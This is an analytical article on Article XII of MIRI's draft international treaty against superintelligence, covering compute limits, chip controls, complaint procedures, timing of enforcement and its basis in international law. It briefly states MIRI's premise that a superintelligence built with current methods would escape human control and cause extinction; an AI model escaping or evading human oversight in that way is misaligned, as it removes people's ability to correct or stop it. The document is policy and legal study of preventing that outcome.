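# Protective actions against prohibited superintelligence development in MIRI's draft treaty

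## The draft agreement and what it prohibits

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI whose cognitive abilities would far exceed those of any human. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects that a superintelligence built with present methods would escape human control and probably cause human extinction. In 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement under which states would stop anyone from building one. Most of the draft follows the pattern of nuclear arms control, with numerical limits, declared facilities and inspectors. Article XII, which is more unusual, authorises member states, or "Parties", to take "Protective Actions" against prohibited AI development anywhere, including in countries that never joined. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of computer chips and military strikes on AI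 hardware.

### History of the draft

The idea of enforcing a halt by force predates the draft. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), a TIME magazine article by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, responded to an open letter that proposed a six-month pause in large AI training runs. Yudkowsky argued that the moratorium had to be worldwide and indefinite, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted states to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system and to track every graphics processor sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was assembling a large cluster of these processors, he wrote, the other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

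Two years later the Technical Governance Team turned much of this into treaty language. Team member Aaron Scher presented an early version with sixteen articles in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* The following month MIRI published a full text online, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI said that members of both houses of the US Congress had asked what legislation would help, and offered the text as a sketch for a world whose leaders had already recognised the danger.

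MIRI described the drafters as "not well-versed in international law", called the numbers in the text guesses, and said the team had "possibly made some foolish mistakes". An error about when one state may bomb another is harder to repair than an error in a reporting deadline, so these admissions matter most for Article XII.

A revised text came out in November 2025 as an appendix to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The September draft had proposed a global treaty with a new international agency. The November draft describes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other states would join over time. MIRI's later publications all refer to this version. In May 2026 MIRI published *Summary*, a short plain-language guide to the fifteen articles. In July 2026 the main paper appeared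 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026). The proceedings leave out the appendices, so the wording of Article XII is available only in the arXiv version, to which the conference paper refers readers.

No government has taken up the proposal, and Scher and colleagues state in their abstract that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI answers that many policies lack support until they suddenly gain it, and that a near miss or a surge of public concern could quickly change the situation. It does not expect states to adopt the whole text at once. It proposes starting with a joint US-Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and moving gradually to binding limits.

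### The limits

The central prohibition concerns training, the process that adjusts a model's internal parameters until the model performs well. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. Article IV bans any run above 10^24 FLOP, which the draft calls the Strict Threshold. Developers had already passed that level when the team chose it. Scher and colleagues give figures of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, both near-frontier models of 2025, and they put the number of existing models above the threshold at between 50 and 100. They would have preferred to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, and computation is easy to measure.

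A lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, applies to post-training, which means further training of an existing model. Any work on a model older than the agreement counts as post-training. The reason is that developers cannot recall the parameters of the many large models they have released to the public, but states can still stop people from improving those models on a large scale.

Runs that stay under these ceilings but exceed 10^22 FLOP need permission. The state must report the run in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates monitoring under the November draft, and include the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing while present at the facility, and either side can refuse. Under the September draft, a state only had to report such a run, which counted as approved if the agency did not reply or ask for more time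 within thirty days. The November change makes it easier to violate the agreement, because a run in this range is now a violation if it lacks either side's written approval. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval in either version. The Technical Body may also grant exemptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for work such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

Inspectors cannot observe computations directly, so the draft also controls the chips that perform them. It measures chips against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Any set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s is a "covered chip cluster" if the chips sit in one place, share fast network links or work together on a task. Parties would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find all such clusters on their territory and bring them into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost around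 $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals.

The number 16 follows from the training limits. At the low numerical precision common in AI work, and with the chips busy half the time, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. Scher and colleagues calculate that they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore carry out a run that needs approval, but a run above the Strict Threshold would be very slow. Scher had earlier put the limit at eight, in the August talk.

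Article VIII restricts research, which MIRI acknowledges is controversial and normally a bad idea. According to an estimate MIRI cites in support, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a capability that initially needs 10^24 FLOP would need only 10^22 FLOP, a level that requires no permission, in a little over four years. Single discoveries can bring faster reductions. According to the same line of research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brought a 7.2-fold reduction on its own. Article VIII therefore covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, techniques for spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The Technical Body sorts such research into work that states must monitor and work they must forbid.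 Applied research, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, remains open as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the Technical Body can immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, approves it for longer. This flexibility suits a fast-moving field, but an activity could become a violation at very short notice.

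### The presumption of intent

Article II defines ASI as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition is nearly useless for enforcement because nobody can apply it to a system that does not exist yet, and it would be too late to act once a system clearly met it. A developer could also say, perhaps sincerely, that it was building a better coding assistant.

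Article XII permits force only against activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI". Parties are to presume that aim whenever AI development lacks the Technical Body's explicit authorisation and violates the limits in Article IV. A state that wanted to act against an illegal training run would therefore have to show that the run was taking place and how large it was, but not what anyone intended. Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps in general on similar grounds, citing the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which avoided arguments over vaguer wording by limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

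A drawback of the rule is that it treats harmless and dangerous projects alike. A company that trained a translation system with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and no exemption would count as a builder of superintelligence, and it would have no way under Article II to rebut the charge. A company in a Party state can ask for an exemption beforehand, but a developer in a non-Party state has almost no way to do so, because Article I reserves internationally supervised AI work for Parties.

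The presumption refers only to Article IV, which covers training. A hidden chip cluster or a forbidden research programme violates other articles, so a state that wished to use force against one would need separate evidence of its purpose. The draft also leaves unclear whether "the limits described in Article IV" means only the outright bans or includes the approval rule, which starts at 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold for the outright ban on new training. If the approval rule is included, a week's unapproved work on about 16 H100s would be enough to trigger the presumption. A real treaty would have to settle which reading applies.

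### Why the draft provides for enforcement

Inspectors, cameras and whistleblowers can reveal that a state is cheating in secret, but they cannot stop a state that expels the inspectors and trains its model openly, or one that never admitted them. Scher and colleagues write that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, so the coalition has to rely on nonproliferation and enforcement for those.

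Other arms-control agreements have the same weakness. The 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) probably kept the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI believes it could not survive even one with ASI, and compares a single superintelligence, whoever builds it, to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Everything in Article XII depends on that judgment. A reader who thinks that a superintelligence might well be controllable, or that the first one would not be decisive, has much less reason to accept force as a remedy.

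The authors think the agreement must apply worldwide because competitors are close behind. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, they think someone else would probably reach the same point within a couple of years.

The draft lets AI chips keep running under supervision so that people can go on using existing AI systems. This adds to the burden on enforcement, because a government that seized the monitored data centres on its own soil would have the hardware ready, and the other Parties might have little time to stop it. MIRI considered but decided against a stricter plan to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. Under that plan, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give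 the others ample time to respond.

### Denial of chips and the duty not to impede

The agreement's first measure against states outside it is to deny them hardware. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-Parties. Other advanced chips, including the processors in phones and laptops, may go to non-Parties only with the Technical Body's authorisation. Among Parties, the rules are looser for chips than for chip-making equipment. This is because AI chips go out of date within a few years, but a state that acquired a chip industry as a Party and then withdrew could supply itself for much longer.

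Denying AI chips to non-Parties is plausible because production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain, though China would be a founding member of the coalition. Export controls also do little about chips that a non-Party already owns. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty with those below 100.

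The same policy gives states a reason to join. In its announcement of the November draft, MIRI names access to supervised AI infrastructure as the natural reward for membership, and economic sanctions and visa bans as stronger pressure on states that stay out. Scher described the sequence more bluntly in the August talk: make the hardware and knowledge hard to get, treat as pariahs any states that persist, and destroy their AI infrastructure as a last resort.

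Article I requires each Party to assist, "or not impede", reasonable measures that other Parties take to prevent ASI development in non-Party states. The NPT has a weaker counterpart, in which nuclear-armed states promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. As MIRI points out, Article I does not oblige any Party to enforce the ban on non-Parties, so a Party can meet its duty by standing aside. The draft does not fully specify what counts as impeding. For example, it does not say whether a Party that closed its airspace to another Party's bombers would be impeding a reasonable measure. The duty covers only measures directed at non-Parties. For measures against a Party, the draft relies on a separate promise in Article XII not to retaliate.

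## The steps from suspicion to force, and the limits on them

A Party that suspects another Party of breaking the agreement can use the complaints procedure in Article XI before it considers force. Article XII covers Protective Actions against both Parties and non-Parties. The Council can recommend force at the end of a complaint, but Article XII does not require a state to complain first.

### Complaints between Parties

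The complaining state notifies the suspected state and informs the Executive Council and the Director-General, who heads the Coalition Technical Body. The suspected state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to 10 days for an explanation. They think 5 days may still be too long.

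If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council to adjudicate. The Council shares relevant information it holds and may have the Technical Body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The complaining state can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

A challenge inspection requires the Council's approval and credible information about dangerous AI activity. Once the Council calls for one, the host state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, other states may watch the site, and officials from a Party may search people and vehicles that leave it, which makes it harder to carry away chips or records. Both the host and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors, and the Technical Body keeps lists of acceptable inspectors to avoid delay.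 No Party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

The draft does not say what happens if the host rejects every inspector or refuses to let them in. That would breach Article X, but a breach of Article X is not grounds for force under Article XII. To justify force, other states would have to argue that the refusal was evidence of a hidden training run or chip cluster.

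If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. The Council has no forces of its own, so it depends on willing states to carry out sanctions and Protective Actions. Milder controls are available at declared facilities, where the Technical Body can order a pause in an approved training run that shows worrying results, and operators must switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Article VII also mentions mechanisms that would let the Council disable chips remotely. These controls could end a violation without force, unless the host state had already removed them.

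The deadlines apply only to the suspected state's reply and the inspectors' access. Scher and colleagues hope that a timetable of hours and days will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they act, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council to approve an inspection or reach a finding. The September draft did require a vote if the Council could not reach consensus on a question within 24 hours, though this rule was in a paragraph about technical changes.

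### Non-Parties

Very little of this applies to a state outside the agreement. Article XI covers only concerns that one Party raises about another, so a non-Party has no right to a notice or to five days to explain itself. The Council may ask a non-Party for information, but the non-Party has no duty to answer. A follow-up post by MIRI about non-Parties lists 24-hour challenge inspections among the coalition's tools, but the agreement cannot bind a state that never joined it, so these inspections would need that state's consent.

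For non-Parties, the remaining tools are intelligence, economic and diplomatic pressure, and Protective Actions. Article X encourages but does not require Parties to help detect dangerous work in non-Party states. An innocent non-Party would therefore have fewer chances to clear its name than an innocent Party, even though the coalition would probably know less about the non-Party's activities.

### The conditions for a Protective Action

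Article XII permits a Party to act when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out activities aimed at ASI, or "imminently intends" to, in violation of Article I or Articles IV to VIII. The draft does not define credible evidence, and the acting state does not have to show its evidence to anyone beforehand. "Other actor" includes companies, so a Party could act against a private data centre even if the host government knew nothing about the project. The presumption of intent helps a state more when it has found an illegal training run in progress than when the run has not begun, because in the second case it needs credible evidence that the plan is real and close to execution.

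A non-Party cannot violate an agreement it never joined. Article XII presumably means conduct that would violate the agreement if a Party engaged in it, and a final text would need to make this explicit.

The action must be "necessary and proportionate to prevent such activities". Under this wording, force must be proportionate to what is needed to stop the project, not to the harm the project might cause. Almost any attack would look proportionate if weighed against human extinction. Under the narrower test, a state that could stop a training run by sabotaging the cooling system should not bomb the building. But the draft gives no such examples, and a government could easily slip into weighing force against the possible harm instead.

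Protective Actions "should be used as a last resort", after other approaches such as those listed in Article XII: trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The article does not specify how many of these a state must try, for how long, or who decides that they have failed. The commentary is stricter and reserves military action for cases where all other diplomacy has failed. The article does not require the prior measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which it does not define.

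The wording of these limits became softer between the two drafts. In the September draft, Protective Actions "shall be preceded" by other approaches and Parties "shall minimize" collateral harm. The November draft changes these phrases to "are preceded" and "minimize". Treaty lawyers usually read "shall" as creating a binding duty, and the November draft still uses it elsewhere, for example when it requires states to report training runs.

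MIRI has not been consistent about whether sanctions count as Protective Actions. Article XII places sanctions before Protective Actions, but MIRI's follow-up post describes "gradually escalating protective actions" that begin with sanctions and proceed through cyber operations to the seizure or disabling of hardware. This matters because Parties promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions. If sanctions are only a prior measure, a sanctioned Party may respond with sanctions of its own. It may not do so if they are Protective Actions, but the state that imposes them must then publish a statement and submit to review. The text of Article XII supports treating sanctions as a prior measure.

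### What the acting state may do

The permitted measures include sabotaging AI development through cyber operations, intercepting or seizing covered chip clusters, disabling or destroying AI hardware by military action, and physically disabling facilities that directly support the work. All of these target equipment and buildings, but the list is illustrative and does not expressly rule out action against researchers. This matters because forbidden research is one of the violations that can justify a Protective Action, and researchers would keep their knowledge even if their chips were destroyed.

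The agreement's reporting requirements would make an attack easier. Parties must report the location and number of the chips in their declared facilities, which gives other members much of the information they would need to target those facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would help states disable the chips if a Party persisted in a violation.

Acting states minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", so the success of the mission comes first. Scher and colleagues considered keeping data centres away from cities but left the idea out, partly because many data centres are already near cities and partly because they think states could shut them down without much collateral damage. Under the draft, Parties should still avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers. This is meant to make monitoring easier,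 but it would also reduce the risk that a strike on an AI cluster would disable a hospital's or bank's records.

A Protective Action may not serve as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. Article XII bans annexation and permanent occupation but not temporary occupation, which a state might need to seize a large cluster and ship the chips out.

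The acting state must also publish a statement that explains the protective purpose, identifies the targeted activities and assets, and promises to stop once specified conditions are met. It may delay publication until "security permits", and for covert cyber sabotage that delay could be very long. The statement does not have to include the evidence.

An action must end if the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has stopped, if the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the relevant chips or other assets, or if the acting state decides that the threat has passed. Certification may be hard to obtain when the acting state is the United States or China, because each can veto the Technical Body's decisions. A target government with no such assets to surrender or destroy might then have no way to end the action without the acting state's agreement.

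### Retaliation and review

Parties promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action meeting the article's requirements is neither aggression nor a justification for force. The promise does not bind non-Parties, which keep whatever right they have to retaliate. It might not restrain Parties either. If another state bombs a Party's data centre, that Party will probably deny the violation or call the attack disproportionate, and if it is right, the promise does not apply. It would have to choose its response before any review could settle the question.

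The Council reviews every Protective Action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the same remedies as for other violations. Most of these are better suited to prohibited AI development than to an attack on the wrong target. The Council could call for sanctions against the attacker, but the draft doesn't provide for compensation or set a deadline for the review.

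### Who decides

The September draft gave these judgments to a Council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected for two-year terms to represent different regions. Each member had one vote, and a majority could approve an inspection or find a violation, with no veto for the permanent members. The Council also had to report its review of each Protective Action to a conference of all the Parties.

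The November Council starts with only the United States and China, an arrangement that Scher and colleagues kept in the 2026 conference paper. The Council can admit other members and invite selected Parties to take part in its debates. All "proactive" decisions require consensus, which MIRI calls governance "by unanimous consensus" in its May 2026 summary. The November draft also removes the report to all Parties.

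The draft does not require a member to recuse itself when a case concerns its own conduct. Under this wording, the United States could block an inspection of an American site, a finding that it had violated the agreement, or a finding that one of its strikes was disproportionate. China could do the same, and either could protect an ally. The draft does not define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that a finding about a past violation falls outside the consensus rule, but the draft provides no other way to make such a finding.

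Scher and colleagues defend the smaller Council by arguing that no agreement could work without both countries, and that each would join only if doing so served its security interests. They also expect each country to rely mainly on its own intelligence, so the Technical Body must pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. Other Parties have no right to this information, although the Council should share what is relevant with a state that brings a complaint.

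A Party can use force even if a veto blocks a verdict, because Article XII gives the power to act to "a State Party" without requiring the Council's approval. In their commentary on Article XI, Scher and colleagues say that no agreement can stop a state from taking protective action it considers necessary for its own security.

Suppose China had satellite evidence of a hidden training run in Nevada. The United States could veto an inspection, and China could sabotage the cluster on its own judgment. The Council would then have to review the sabotage, but the two governments would probably disagree about that too, and either could block a finding. A smaller Party would have the same permission to act against an American project but would probably lack the means.

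### Withdrawal

A Party may leave the treaty if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition common in arms-control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice, the same period the Outer Space Treaty requires. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days.

During those 12 months, Article XV requires the withdrawing state to help the other parties certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either move its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, into the custody of a body that the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. A state that complied would give up most of the hardware that might have motivated it to withdraw. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

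A state that has left the treaty remains subject to Protective Actions if credible evidence shows that it is working towards ASI. Otherwise, any Party could escape Article XII by withdrawing. MIRI considers departing states an unusually large risk because the coalition should include the countries that hold most of the world's AI hardware. A former member would also lose the right to notice and explanation under Article XI.

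This approach has limits. The Security Council sanctioned North Korea after it left the NPT and tested a bomb in 2006, but as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme. They suggest stronger barriers that negotiators could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several states renew their licences. With such controls, the other Parties might not need to attack a state that withdrew from the treaty and kept its chips.

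### The time available

A rough calculation shows how often states could complete these steps before a violation was over. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at the standard 16-bit precision. If it is busy half the time, it averages 5 × 10^14. Dividing the size of a training run by that rate and by the number of chips gives the time the run would take:

| H100 chips | 10^22 FLOP (approval required above this) | 10^23 FLOP (limit for post-training) | 10^24 FLOP (Strict Threshold) |
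|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |

At 8-bit precision, which Scher and colleagues assume in their own estimates, the chips work about twice as fast, so all of these times halve.

The suspected state has five days to explain itself and one day to give inspectors access to the site. If it uses all that time, the complaints procedure takes at least six days, even if the Council approves the inspection instantly. A training run on 16 chips would still be years from the Strict Threshold when the inspectors arrived. A run on 1,000 chips would be about a quarter of the way there, leaving other states about 17 days to take any further steps, and sanctions and visa bans rarely change a government's policy that quickly.

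Any cluster of more than about 4,600 H100s could pass the 10^24 FLOP threshold before the five days allowed for an explanation were over, and 10,000 chips would pass it in less than half that time. Clusters of around 10,000 are also the ones that intelligence services could probably find, so the projects that are easiest to detect leave the least time for procedure. A developer can also copy a finished model's parameters and move them elsewhere, so a strike after the run might destroy the chips but leave the model intact.

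A developer could try to stay hidden by splitting the work among many small clusters, a tactic that MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) discusses. Sixty-three sites with 16 chips each would have about the same capacity as the 1,000-chip cluster. Slow connections between the sites would probably lengthen the run, but other states might also take longer to notice it.

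On these figures, a state would nearly always have to invoke the emergency exception to stop a large run before it crossed the threshold. The last-resort rule and the prior measures would therefore restrain the state only in slower cases.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold below the level at which they expect danger, however, so a run that crosses it would not necessarily create a superintelligence. A run a hundred times larger than the threshold, at 10^26 FLOP, would take 10,000 H100s almost eight months. If only runs of that size were dangerous, states would have time to complain, inspect and impose at least some sanctions before they considered an attack. But Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities.

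The draft does not specify whether a situation is "time-sensitive" when a run is about to cross the legal limit or only when it is about to become dangerous. A run on 10,000 chips could reach the legal limit in two days but take several months to become dangerous. The draft leaves the choice between these readings to the state that wants to attack. Negotiators could narrow the exception by requiring that state to show that a run would reach a specified dangerous size before an inspection could take place.

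## The legal basis and the historical precedents

Article XII opens with a legal argument for Protective Actions. It holds that superintelligence developed anywhere on Earth would threaten every Party, and that Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves states' right to defend themselves. Because the threat is so large and could arrive so quickly, self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". Scher and colleagues' commentary lists cases in which states used sanctions, sabotage or bombs against weapons programmes. The legal argument is much stronger between states that have joined the agreement than against states that have not.

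### Self-defence under the Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which considers the sabotage of Chinese AI data, lists three exceptions: consent by the target state, Security Council authorisation under Chapter VII, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. Article XII of the draft treaty relies on self-defence.

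Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, and on MIRI's account it would not usually be a preparation for one. MIRI mainly fears that a developer will lose control of its system and die along with everyone else. Self-defence presupposes an attacker, and such a developer does not intend to attack anybody. Article 51 fits better if a government plans to conquer its rivals with an obedient superintelligence, but the draft does not confine Protective Actions to that case.

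Many lawyers accept that a state need not wait to be attacked before using force in self-defence. The usual test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers commonly call force against an imminent attack "pre-emptive" and force against a more distant danger "preventive". In 2004 a panel of experts advising the UN Secretary-General concluded that states may act alone against imminent attacks but must take more distant threats to the Security Council.

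Most of what Article XII permits is preventive, although it uses the word "pre-emptive". A state may act when another "imminently intends" to begin prohibited work, even if no attack is imminent. Crossing the Strict Threshold is also poor evidence of an imminent attack, because Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect danger.

Article 51 also requires a state acting in self-defence to report to the Security Council immediately, and the state's right lasts only until the Council has taken the necessary measures. But Article XII lets the acting state delay its public statement and does not require it to stop when the Council acts.

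Some lawyers apply the Charter strictly even to nuclear programmes. Naderi's *Weapons of Legal Justification* (2026) rejects the claim that Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 were lawful pre-emptive self-defence. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that neither self-defence nor Security Council authorisation justified the American attack on Iran in 2026. Lawyers who hold these views would be even less likely to accept an attack on a company training a language model.

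### Arguments for a wider right

A government lawyer defending a Protective Action would probably argue that an attack is "imminent" when a state has its last chance to prevent it. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that states judge imminence partly by the scale of the expected harm and by whether they will have another opportunity to act. If nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed, the last opportunity to act might come while it was being trained.

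The same reasoning would justify attacks on many nuclear programmes, since a bomb is also easier to stop before anyone has built it. However, states can deter a nuclear-armed rival by threatening to retaliate, but probably could not deter a superintelligence that had escaped control. On MIRI's assumptions, the argument is therefore stronger for ASI than for nuclear weapons, though it will not persuade a government that considers extinction unlikely.

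In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The opinion was about which weapons a state may use when defending itself, so it does not settle when the right to self-defence begins. It does suggest that some judges would be reluctant to rule against a state fighting for its existence.

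Lubin's *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025) criticises the law on force for covering only the start and conduct of war and neglecting the development of military technology in peacetime. An article in Just Security argues that lawyers can apply general rules to new technologies through "evolutionary interpretation". If nearly every state accepted that ASI development could trigger the right of self-defence, their practice might gradually change how lawyers read Article 51. But the article also notes that the ban on force applies regardless of a weapon's technology.

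Legal support for regulating AI is also growing. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate it, based partly on the right to life. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, urge international legal efforts to do so. But a duty to regulate AI does not by itself allow one state to bomb a data centre in another. Even under the right to life, lethal force is typically justified by an imminent threat to human life, so the problem of imminence arises here too.

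The separate defence of necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It suits an accidental catastrophe better than self-defence does because it does not require an attacker. But it cannot excuse aggression, and a state that contributed to the danger cannot use it. That last condition would make the defence harder for the United States and China to use, because their companies lead AI development.

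Private projects raise another legal difficulty, because the host government may have done nothing wrong. Some states claim a right to attack armed groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. This doctrine is controversial, and Terranova (2023) suggests dropping the "unable" part, which would protect governments that lack the means to act. The doctrine was also designed for groups that carry out attacks, which AI companies ordinarily do not.

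### Consent and non-Parties

Article XII has a firmer legal basis among the treaty's members because a state may consent to the use of force on its own territory. Earlier treaties have included similar provisions. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, although the Union's Assembly, rather than individual members, decides whether to do so.

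The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus is closer to Article XII. It allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act alone if joint action proved impossible, but only to restore the situation the treaty had established. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and Turkish troops are still there. Article XII similarly restricts the purpose of protective actions, but the Cyprus case gives reason to doubt that such wording would restrain a state once its forces had moved in.

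Advance consent is also open to challenge. If a government objects as another state's bombers approach, it has arguably withdrawn its consent, and lawyers disagree about whether an earlier treaty can override that objection. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other agreement. The attacker would answer that force used with consent does not violate the Charter, so there is no conflict. The draft's legal basis would be stronger if each Party expressly consented to specified actions on its own territory. At present, Parties authorise one another to act and agree not to treat qualifying actions as aggression, so their consent has to be inferred.

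Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. The agreement therefore cannot make AI training unlawful for a non-Party or remove that state's protection under the UN Charter, though it can bar Parties from retaliating on the non-Party's behalf. A treaty rule can come to bind outside states if states generally accept it as customary law, but that usually takes time, and the states that most wanted to build ASI would presumably object throughout.

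Former members fall between Parties and states that never joined. Withdrawal normally ends a state's obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise, as Article XV does. The remaining Parties could therefore argue that a departing state had accepted the risk of Protective Actions when it joined. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, however, obligations under the Charter would still prevail over that promise if the two conflicted.

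### Data centres as targets

Even if a state had a right to use force, the laws of war would limit what it could attack. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker must treat a data centre as civilian unless the available information shows that it contributes effectively to military action or is intended to do so. Such a contribution can be hard to establish. According to *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), no public information shows whether the data centres it discusses were directly supporting military operations.

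A company's training run might have no military purpose. Destroying it could reduce the risk from ASI without offering a military advantage in the usual sense, and the data centre would then be an unlawful target. If the site also served the armed forces, the attacker would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians who depended on it. The draft puts the mission first, whereas the laws of war require an attacker to cancel a strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive, even if the mission then fails.

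### Chapter VII and North Korea

Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as an example of protective action written into international law. Under Chapter VII, the Security Council can identify a threat to peace, impose sanctions and authorise force. UN members must carry out its binding decisions whether or not they have signed any other treaty. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council required all states to prevent private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

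A similar resolution on ASI would solve most of the problem with non-Parties. But Chapter VII gives the decision to the Council, whereas Article XII lets a single Party act on its own judgment. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members. Russia, Britain and France would all have to vote for it or abstain, and the Council could not authorise force against the United States or China over that country's objection.

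MIRI also cites Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, to support the rule that a state remains subject to Protective Actions after it withdraws. The case supports a narrower conclusion, because the Security Council's authority came from the Charter, which still bound North Korea after it left the NPT, and the resolution imposed sanctions without authorising force. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads.

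### Sanctions, sabotage and airstrikes against Iran

Iran is MIRI's main example, and states have tried nearly every measure in Article XII against it. The Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions from 2006 to 2010. Over roughly the same period, Iran went from a few hundred uranium-enriching centrifuges to about 19,000 in 2013. The sanctions did not stop the expansion, but together with separate American and European measures, they probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate.

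Under the resulting 2015 nuclear deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspection. By American estimates, the time it would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. No other measure on the list had such a clear and well-measured benefit, and this one was achieved by negotiation. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

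The deal's "snapback" procedure let a participant restore UN sanctions without facing a veto. Britain, France and Germany used it, and the sanctions returned in September 2025. A year later, China and Russia were still blocking the work of the UN committee that oversees the sanctions by refusing to recognise it, according to Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The November draft lacks even a snapback, so either founding member could prevent the Executive Council from calling for sanctions.

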